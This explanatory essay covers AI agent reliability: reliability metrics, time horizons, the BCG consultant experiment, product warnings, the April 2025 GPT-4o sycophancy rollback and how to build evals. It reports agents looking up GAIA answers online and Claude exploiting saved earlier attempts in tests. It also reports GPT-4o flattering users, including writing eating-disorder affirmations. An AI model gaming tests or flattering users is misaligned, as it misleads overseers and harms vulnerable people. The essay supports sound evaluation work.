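Regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors have long asked for more than good average performance. The US aviation authority, for example, has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from such industries and defines twelve metrics for them, each scored from 0 to 1.

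| Dimension | What it covers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task go the same way | Outcome; mix of actions; order of actions; use of time and money |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with faults and small changes | Tool failures; changed data formats; rephrased requests |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence shows when it will fail | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
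| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Compliance; severity of harm |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. Consistent failure scores as high as consistent success by design, because a company can have its staff handle the requests that an agent always fails, but it can't plan for an agent that fails 40% of the time on everything.

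Robustness to rephrasing is the accuracy on reworded requests divided by the accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The researchers also made tools fail at random 20% of the time, and most agents coped well. Several had more trouble with rewording. This weakness would be odd in a person, and it is a problem for products because customers choose their own words.

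The researchers measured predictability by asking each agent after a task how confident it was. Calibration is how closely these reports match the agent's success rates. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher reported confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An agent that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for choosing which cases a person should check. Discrimination is therefore probably the most useful of the twelve metrics to a team that wants its agent to abstain. Calibration has improved in recent models, while discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files.

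The Brier score combines the two properties. It is one minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0.

The safety score is one minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, so it scored 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.96. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all the models. An LLM judge looked for the violations, and its mistakes add some error to the scores. Rabanser and colleagues average the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score and report safety separately, because including it in the average would hide rare but serious harm.

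### Accuracy improved faster

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, and the newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives their results averaged over GAIA and the 26 sound airline tasks. Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. The most accurate agent ranked third in reliability.

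The next table compares three of the models on the airline tasks, using Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracy and outcome consistency. Those figures fit three runs of each task exactly, although the paper describes five.

| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
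|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Successful runs out of 78 | 16 | 47 | 62 |
| Tasks with mixed results out of 26 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. The overall scores alone are weak support for this because accuracy and reliability have such different scales. A model that nearly always fails can score well on consistency, and Claude 3 Haiku's robustness score had almost no room to rise. More than four-fifths of GPT-5.5's lead over Claude 3 Haiku in overall reliability came from predictability. The researchers measure predictability with the Brier score, which depends partly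 on accuracy. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on predictability, but it could have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% confidence every time.

The last two rows are better evidence. Successful runs almost quadrupled from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, while the number of tasks with mixed results fell only from seven to five. Claude 3 Haiku consistently failed most tasks and GPT-5.5 consistently solved most of them, but nobody could predict whether either model would succeed on a given run of its mixed-result tasks.

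By the same figures, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks in all three runs, a pass^3 of 69% or 73%. If each run had solved each task independently at the model's average rate, pass^3 would have been 50%. GPT-5.2's pass^3 was 46% or 50%. With only 26 tasks, each one changes pass^3 by almost four percentage points.

GPT-5.5 was less dependable on GAIA, with an accuracy of 62.8% and a consistency of 0.61, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor. Many agents had looked up GAIA's answers on websites that host copies of the test. The researchers discovered this while preparing the final version and blocked the common sites.

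Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate study because no agent is close to always being right on realistic tasks, which would also make it perfectly consistent. GPT-5.5's results support them, but the tracker does not cover the leading models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Kelly and colleagues found that new versions of a model sometimes answered single questions much more consistently than the previous ones, and the same may have happened with agents.

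### Seventy steps at 99%

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%, chance of getting all the steps right in a 70-step task. To finish 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one mistake in 7,000 steps.

The multiplication assumes that mistakes are independent and final, and that all steps are equally hard. Changing one assumption at a time, with invented numbers, gives very different results:

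| Assumption | Average success per step | Chance of completing 70 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, final mistakes and equal steps | 99% | 49% |
| All mistakes fall in one task in ten | 99% | 90% |
| The agent repairs four of every five mistakes | 99% before repairs | 87% |
| 69 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one 60% | 99.3% | 56% |

Mistakes cluster when some tasks contain something the model handles badly. In the second row, the agent fails 10% of the steps in the difficult tasks and none in the others, so it completes all of the ordinary tasks and almost none of the difficult ones. A company that can recognize the difficult tasks beforehand has a usable product, even though the agent's average success rate per step is the same as in the first row.

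Whether an agent can recover depends on the mistake. An agent that searches for the wrong order can search again, but in Mei Davis's case an exchange made too early permanently rules out the return. Yao and colleagues found that retail tasks became harder as the number of required database changes rose. A team would want a check before the agent makes such changes, or a limit on which ones it may make. Some mistakes also make later ones more likely, because the agent keeps working from a false record of the situation. In that case, even the first row is too optimistic.

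The last row shows why a per-step average can lead a team to work on the wrong steps. Perfecting all 69 easy steps would raise the chance of success from 56% to 60%, while raising the difficult step from 60% to 90% would bring it to 84%. In customer service, the difficult step may well be deciding which rule applies, but a team has to read failed conversations to find out.

### Tasks measured in human hours

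Because it is often unclear what counts as one step, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a whole task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) timed experts on a range of software and reasoning tasks, and their times predicted fairly well which tasks a model could do. METR uses a model's results to fit a curve relating human time to the chance of success. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

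METR also calculates horizons at 80%, and these are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure simply built up with task length, as in the 70-step calculation, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. GPT-5 evidently failed short tasks more often than that calculation predicts, which one would expect if tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty for a model.

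A product usually needs a success rate above 80%. METR models success as a logistic function of the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. Extending that curve from GPT-5's two figures to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, though this is only a rough extrapolation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for models than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A standard curve may therefore be least accurate for the short tasks that many products consist of.

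Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that would take a person that long, which is more than three working days. We can't infer these models' 80% horizon from GPT-5's ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, because that ratio may not hold for them. Rabanser and colleagues consider even a 90% success rate unacceptable for an agent that works alone if its failures are unpredictable, though such an agent may be a useful assistant to someone who checks its work.

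Long time horizons are also hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human times changed the doubling time of the horizon by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so the rate of progress is better established than any one model's horizon.

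A horizon measured on software is a poor guide to performance on other work. GPT-5.5 failed about one in five of the airline requests, most of which a trained clerk could presumably handle in minutes. In the same year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a software horizon of about 12 hours.

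## Consultants who could not tell where GPT-4 was weak

Someone using a chatbot at work usually sees one answer and has to decide whether to trust it, whereas the developer of an agent can run the same request many times before releasing it. In 2023, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested how well consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) made that decision when using OpenAI's GPT-4, in the experiment that gave the "jagged frontier" its name. GPT-4 is long out of date, and current models may well solve the problem it got wrong. But people could trust a wrong answer, as the consultants did, from any model whose abilities are uneven.

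### Two kinds of work and three conditions

The 758 participants were junior consultants from around the world. The researchers first measured each consultant's skill on a task without AI, then randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of work and one of three conditions: no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 after about 30 minutes of training. Success counted toward the consultants' annual bonuses.

The first kind of work was inventing a product. Consultants proposed at least ten ideas for a shoe aimed at a neglected market, planned its launch, and wrote slogans and a press release. Graders who did not know which consultants had used GPT-4 scored the results on creativity, persuasiveness, analysis and writing.

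The second was a business case about Kleding, a fictitious company with separate brands for men, women and children. Its chief executive could invest in only one brand to increase revenue, and wanted to know which. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's finances and notes from interviews with company insiders. Finding the one right answer meant combining the figures with subtle hints in the interviews. *How People Can Create—and Destroy—Value with Generative AI* (Candelon, Krayer and colleagues, 2023), BCG's account of the experiment, explains that the researchers deliberately made the case complex enough for GPT-4's first answer to be wrong. A consultant could still solve it alone, or by prompting GPT-4 to think the problem through.

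GPT-4 helped nearly everyone with the product task. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a summary by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard of the version of the study published in *Organization Science*, reports that consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The BCG account had put the gain in quality at 40%. Consultants in the lower half of the skill ranking improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

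On the Kleding case, GPT-4 made the consultants worse:

| Condition | Correct answers on the Kleding case |
|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% |
| GPT-4 after training | 60% |

The two GPT-4 groups averaged 65.3%, about 19 percentage points below the 84.5% average of the consultants without AI. The BCG account gives the loss as 23%, which is roughly the same drop relative to 84.5%. GPT-4 processed the figures correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews. Many consultants accepted its conclusion, and many told the researchers that they found its reasoning very convincing. Candelon and colleagues point out that GPT-4 produced this reasoning after its recommendation, so it was a justification rather than a record of how the model reached the answer.

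On the product task, quality tended to drop by about 17 percentile points for every 10% that a consultant's answer diverged from GPT-4's draft. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that copying the draft would have worked well. Copying GPT-4's first answer to the Kleding case, however, meant getting it wrong. Both answers were fluent and confident. Skill gave only partial protection, since even the top-ranked consultants did 17% worse on the Kleding case with GPT-4 than without it.

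Training did not help either. In the session, consultants learned how to write good prompts, saw a demonstration on a sample task, and practiced. Those about to do the Kleding case also saw an example of GPT-4 failing at reasoning, and the trainers cautioned them against relying on it heavily for such problems. They then did about 11 points worse than the consultants who had used GPT-4 without training. Candelon and colleagues suspect that the session made them overconfident. Because the session combined the warning with prompting lessons, the experiment can't show which part made them do worse, and a warning alone might have had a different effect. Still, they did worse despite a warning more specific than those most products display.

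The 19-point figure shows that people who could mostly solve a problem alone did worse with a persuasive wrong answer in front of them. It comes from a single case that the researchers built to defeat GPT-4, so it doesn't show how often consultants do worse when they use AI in their ordinary work.

### Why one good answer misleads

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how people judge a language model from a few of its answers. In an online survey, participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgments on questions from 79 tasks. The researchers call the way people revise their estimates the "human generalization function".

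For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A correct answer about a TV sitcom, for example, gave them no reason to revise their view of a model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore steered the survey toward pairs that were likely to change people's minds. They also trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, so people generalize in fairly regular ways. They also react more to failures. BERT's average predicted chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Reacting more to failures is sensible, but it does little to protect a buyer who first sees a product in a successful demonstration.

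These habits work better for judging people than for judging models. Participants who saw a correct answer to an economics question about income and saving became more confident that the model could work out ((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7)), which is −3. Meta's Llama-2 70B answered the economics question correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. It also solved a puzzle about soccer players swapping positions but failed on another with almost the same wording.

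*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, and still did after seeing evidence against it. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to what other people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

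Vafa and colleagues show how such inferences can make a better model perform worse in use. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. The user sees A fail at calculus, so gives it only the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. The user sees B solve a multivariable problem, so gives it all 300 questions, and it gets 200 right, or 67%. B still produces 100 more correct answers than A, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

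To test for this effect, the researchers compared the beliefs that BERT predicted with the answers of eight models. They scored each model on how well people's confidence matched its results, varying the penalty for misplaced trust. GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, for a user who relies on a model whenever its chance of being right seems to be above 50%. It scored worst, at 0.379, for a user who requires 99%, while Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored best, at 0.392.

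The evidence for this reversal is weak. With a 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score mostly reflects how much people would doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that, for each of the eight models, people would be a little over 60% confident on average in its answers to those questions. GPT-4's last place therefore depends on a difference of one or two percentage points in a sample of 500 question pairs. People's misplaced confidence in all eight models is a more dependable finding, and more recent work supports it. Kelly and colleagues found that when a model passes one prompt, its chance of failing a closely related one hardly changes.

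### Gaps in a model's knowledge

Even a user who draws no conclusions from single answers can go wrong by relying on average quality. The economist Joshua Gans explains why in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, a mathematical argument with no measurements of real systems.

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and this number wanders at random along the line, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the farther apart the tasks are. The AI knows the correct answer only at scattered points. For a task between two of these points, it draws a straight line from one known answer to the other and reads off a value. If the task lies at distance a from the known point on its left and distance b from the one on its right, the expected squared error is:

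error = (a × b) / (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. The error in the middle is (1 × 1) / 2 = 0.5 for a gap of length 2 and (4 × 4) / 8 = 2 for a gap of length 8. The average error over a gap is one-sixth of its length. The user may know the AI's average quality but can't tell whether a given task is close to a known point, because the user can't see where those points are.

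Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge, and the gaps to the spans between them. Suppose a bridge alternates between spans of 2 meters and 8 meters. The average span is 5 meters, but the long spans make up 80% of the bridge, so a person at a random point has an 80% chance of being on a long one. The span under that person is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters long on average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox.

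| | Short span | Long span | Average over spans | Average over tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 | 8 | 5 | 6.8 |
| Average squared error | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.13 |

Whether the AI is worth using depends on how much error the user can tolerate. In Gans's model, the benefit of using it on a task is 1 − error/q, where q is small when mistakes do more harm or are hard to check, and the benefit of not using it is 0. If q = 1, the AI looks worth using on a benchmark that gives every span equal weight, because its average error there is 0.83. But the user's average error is 1.13, so using the AI for everything brings an average loss of 0.13 per task.

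Now suppose the AI stays the same, but the user can see its expected error before each task. The user will then rely on the AI anywhere on a short span, and within about 1.17 meters of either end of a long one. These tasks make up 43% of the total. The average benefit across all tasks is 0.24 per task, counting those done without AI as 0.

Better models have smaller gaps, but not necessarily more even ones. Doubling the number of known points could shorten the spans to 1 and 4 meters, which cuts the average error over tasks to 0.57 and makes the AI worth using for everything, but the user still spends 80% of the time on the longer spans. It is more efficient to add points only where they are most needed. Adding one point in the middle of each 8-meter span reduces the average span the user is on from 6.8 to 3.6 meters, while doubling the points everywhere reduces it to 3.4. Adding one in the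 middle of each 2-meter span instead would reduce it only to 6.6. This gives product teams a reason to find and fix the worst failures first, with extra data, a search tool or further training.

Users can also learn for themselves where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that this is slow when tasks differ in many ways. A new version may have different weaknesses. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed the car-wash question that Opus 4.6 had answered correctly.

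The size of the inspection paradox in practice depends on assumptions that may not hold. A team that samples its test cases from real requests will encounter long gaps as often as its users do, so it will get the right average. Real requests also aren't spread evenly along a line. Developers probably collect the most data on common requests, which would keep many users in short gaps, while the overconfidence that Vafa and colleagues found could lead users into long ones. The benefit of knowing where the gaps are depends less on these assumptions. It is greatest when the AI is too unreliable to trust on everything, and it shrinks as the AI improves.

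### What a product can tell its users

Most chatbots warn about their mistakes in a line of small print. Lefkowitz (2026), in *What Would A Serious AI Product Look Like?*, quotes Gemini's "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses" and ChatGPT's "Check important info", and asks how anyone is supposed to know which information is important. Like a sign at the entrance to Gans's bridge warning that some of the spans are weak, the notice is true but doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check, because it is the same for every answer. Checking all of them takes much of the time the product was supposed to save, and Lefkowitz argues that this tempts people to check none.

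A team can avoid much of the problem by offering fewer kinds of task. With an open text box, users have to infer what the model can do from what they have seen. In the example with the two mathematical models, a product that used model B but accepted only arithmetic and multivariable calculus would get 200 out of 200 questions right. Similarly, a consulting firm in 2023 could have offered GPT-4 for product ideas and press releases but not for brand strategy. This approach requires very little judgment from users, but the team has to find the weak areas by testing, and it gives up any excluded tasks that the model would have done well. Weak spots within a permitted task also remain.

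For the tasks that stay, the product can show evidence next to each claim. Lefkowitz proposes a worksheet with the model's claims in one column and space in the other for users to note how they checked each one, along with a large checkbox. In a research tool, the main item would be a quotation that an ordinary program copies word for word from the source, shown with its date and, if possible, its author. Any summary by the model would go underneath in smaller type. Nobody has tested this design, and people can tick a box without reading anything.

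In the Kleding case, quotations would have helped the consultants check the claims in GPT-4's answer, but they would not have shown what the answer left out, which was its mistake. A display for work like this should probably also list the interview passages that the answer did not use, so that the consultant can see what is left to read.

A product can also name the kinds of task on which its model is weak. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested whether people can use such information. Twenty participants decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 to answer each question in a multiple-choice set. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures. No comparison group repeated the questions without studying the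 descriptions, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The sample was also limited to doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

The change in accuracy at anticipating failures varied by subject, from a rise of 60% to 92% in elementary mathematics to a fall of 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios. Where accuracy fell, participants seem to have applied descriptions that did not clearly fit the question. Users given a label such as "weak at multi-step reasoning" have to decide whether it covers their question, so it would be safer for the product to recognize such questions and display the warning.

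Knowing that a model is likely to fail doesn't always lead to a better result. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that this did not make their answers more accurate when they worked with the model. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a person may correctly expect the model to fail and still be unable to answer the question. A warning is therefore more useful if it comes with an alternative, such as a calculator or a colleague who knows the subject.

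A team also has to choose which weaknesses to mention, because users won't remember a long list. Stringham and colleagues use two measures. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a category, and the error ratio is the category's wrong answers divided by its right ones. Suppose a travel assistant makes 40 errors in 400 test questions, and 12 of them are among the 30 questions about visas. A warning about visas has a coverage of 12/40, or 30%, and an error ratio of 12/18, or 0.67. The study treated a ratio of at least 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as worth teaching. A warning about "complicated questions" might cover far more of the errors, but it would appear on so many correct answers that users would probably learn to ignore it.

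Warnings about specific skills may cover a smaller share of errors as models improve. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five skills above the threshold, which together accounted for 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. (The researchers left out another skill on which accuracy was zero.) Most of GPT-4o's errors were therefore in skills at which it was usually right, where a warning about the whole skill would mostly be a false alarm. To catch those errors, a product needs a signal about the individual answer. Gans lists several ways to act on such a signal, including passing doubtful cases to a person and asking the user a clarifying question.

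A team can find out whether any of this works by copying the BCG experiment on a small scale. It would give the same cases to three groups: one without the product, one with it, and one with the product and its warnings. Testing GPT-4 alone would have shown that it got the Kleding case wrong, but not that access to it would lower the consultants' success rate by 19 points. The cases need known answers, as the Kleding case had. One reason overreliance on language models is hard to measure, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), is that much real advice is partly right or a matter of opinion.

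## The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

Most advice can't be checked against a correct answer, so companies that train chatbots also rely on what users like. This misled OpenAI in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did well on the company's tests and in a trial with users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days of releasing it because of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear even when it is false or harmful.

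### Approval as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's updates use reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. Some rewards depend on whether an answer is correct or safe, others on whether users like it. The weight of each reward affects which responses the model becomes more likely to give.

The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. These ratings are useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. Suppose, with invented scores, that a user shows the model a weak business plan:

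| | Score from other rewards | Score from user ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

At the higher weight, training favors the flattering reply, although neither reply has changed. OpenAI believes that something similar happened, and that the update weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also added newer data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no results from training the model without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

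### Good scores and an uneasy team

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on test sets for mathematics, code, conversation and personality, and the results were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new model seemed to like it. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said that these users were also more likely to return daily.

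OpenAI also has experienced testers talk to each new model, and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees described a Slack channel that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created to discuss sycophancy. By both accounts, OpenAI had some warning. It had no sycophancy test in its release process, and it went ahead because the users in the trial liked the model. The Decoder reports that management prioritized engagement.

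The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A model trained to get thumbs-ups should get more of them in a trial, whether it has become more helpful or just more flattering. The trial also relied on totals over many conversations, which a small number of harmful replies would barely change.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. The updated model praised people, but it also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the update had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives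 with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. In May it went further and said that releasing the update was the wrong decision. That is easier to say afterward, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had disliked an update that turned out to be fine. If this happened often, blocking every update they disliked would hold back many good ones. But OpenAI could easily have investigated their unease by giving both versions fifty bad plans and counting how often each one praised them.

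An evaluation set measures only the behaviors that someone thought to include. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and decided that behavior problems can block a release even when the metrics are good. The new tests will help with sycophancy, but the next problem may be different. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit, starting with GPT-5.1, of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The habit did not show up as a drop in test scores. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favored such metaphors. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Nobody would have thought to test for goblins, but a person reading a few dozen "Nerdy" replies might have noticed the habit.

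### Reading a hundred conversations

Companies that build on someone else's model have the same blind spots in their own tests, and public benchmarks don't cover them. hamel.dev's *AI Evals* gives the example of an agent that cancels orders. The team building it needs to know whether the agent picks the right order and whether it waits for the cancellation to go through before telling the customer. A score on PhD-level science questions gives little information about either.

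People usually find out what to test by reading transcripts, the complete records of what users asked and what the system did. *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends starting with about 100 varied transcripts. Someone who knows the product should read at least 30 without a model's help and note anything that seems wrong from the user's point of view. A model can then search the rest for similar problems, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. Suggestions made too early can bias the person's judgment.

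Reading a hundred transcripts is enough to find common failures. If the team picks them at random, a problem that affects 3% of conversations has a 95% chance of appearing. At 1% the chance is 63%, and at 0.1% it is about 10%. Teams can improve the odds by also reading conversations that ended in a complaint. But users who enjoyed being flattered had no reason to complain about GPT-4o, so it makes sense to include some conversations that users rated thumbs-up.

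The next step is to sort the notes into types and count them. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest starting with the first failure in each transcript, because it may have caused the later ones. For the order-cancellation agent, the result might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Type of failure | Transcripts out of 100 | Suitable check |
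|---|---|---|
| Tells the customer the order is canceled before the tool confirms it | 9 | Program: compare the order of the two events |
| Agrees with a customer who is wrong about the refund rules | 6 | LLM judge |
| Gives a confusing explanation of the refund | 4 | LLM judge |
| Cancels the wrong order | 2 | Program: compare the database with the correct result |

The counts don't determine what to fix first, since two wrong cancellations may do more harm than nine premature messages. A person also needs to review the categories. hamel.dev's *What parts of evals can be automated with LLMs?* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that files users' complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, so the team never learns that slow replies are a recurring problem. Reviewers can stop reading when new transcripts no longer add or change categories.

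### From failures to test cases

Anthropic's 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Bug reports and support requests are good sources of these. Husain and Shankar expect a set to grow to 100 cases or more. This is consistent with starting small, because early changes to a product often have effects large enough to detect with a small set, while detecting small effects in a mature product takes more cases.

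Each task should be clear enough that two experts would independently agree on whether an answer passes. Anthropic also advises writing a reference solution that passes every check, to prove that the task is possible. Each case also needs a counterpart in which the opposite behavior is right. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included questions that called for a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple. With only the first kind, the team might have ended up with a model that searched for everything. A test for sycophancy should likewise include customers who are right about the refund rules, because otherwise an agent that contradicts everyone would get a perfect score.

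Tests can also have bugs. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for agents, partly because the grading program rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…". Other tasks were ambiguous, or involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed these problems and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, its score rose to 95%. Because both changed, we can't tell how much of the 53-point gain came from fixing the bugs. According to the guide, when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, it is usually a sign that the task is broken.

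A passing score can be misleading too. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an advantage by looking through the saved history of earlier attempts. Every run should therefore start from a clean copy of the system, without files from earlier runs. For the same reason, Anthropic has people read test transcripts regularly and doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read them.

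Cases that a product passes dependably are still useful for catching regressions. The guide puts tasks that an agent already handles in a regression set, separate from the tasks it struggles with, which show whether it is improving. Nearly everything in the regression set should pass, so a drop means that a change has broken something.

### A program or a judge

If a fixed rule can identify a failure, an ordinary program should check for it, because programs are fast and cheap and give the same result every time. Even a simple check needs a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail, to confirm that it works as intended. Anthropic suggests checking the result rather than the exact steps, since agents often find valid routes that nobody expected. For the cancellation agent, that means looking in the database instead of relying on the agent's message. The timing of that message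 is an exception, because the customer cares about the order of events.

Deciding whether an explanation is confusing takes judgment, so a team that can't have people read every answer usually uses an LLM judge. Anthropic recommends a separate judge for each quality, with clear criteria and the option to reply "Unknown". A judge that scores clarity, tone and accuracy at once is harder to correct when it goes wrong.

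The team then has to test the judge. Husain and Shankar advise having an expert label 100 to 200 outputs as pass or fail for each type of failure, then splitting them into three groups. The smallest, 10% to 20% of the total, supplies examples for the judge's instructions. The team uses another 40% to 45% to find the judge's mistakes and improve the instructions, and keeps the rest for a single final test. Without that last group, the team might adjust the judge until it agreed with the labels used to improve it, and learn little about how well it would judge new outputs.

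Overall agreement with the expert is not enough to validate a judge. If 95% of outputs are good, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time but misses every bad output. *Validate Evaluator*, a set of instructions from skills.sh for checking judges, therefore requires a judge to be right on more than 90% of good outputs and, separately, more than 90% of bad ones.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

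Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones, and it passes 90% of everything a product writes. The true pass rate isn't 90%, because the judge wrongly rejects some good outputs and wrongly accepts some bad ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that medical statisticians have long used for imperfect tests:

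true pass rate = (p + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

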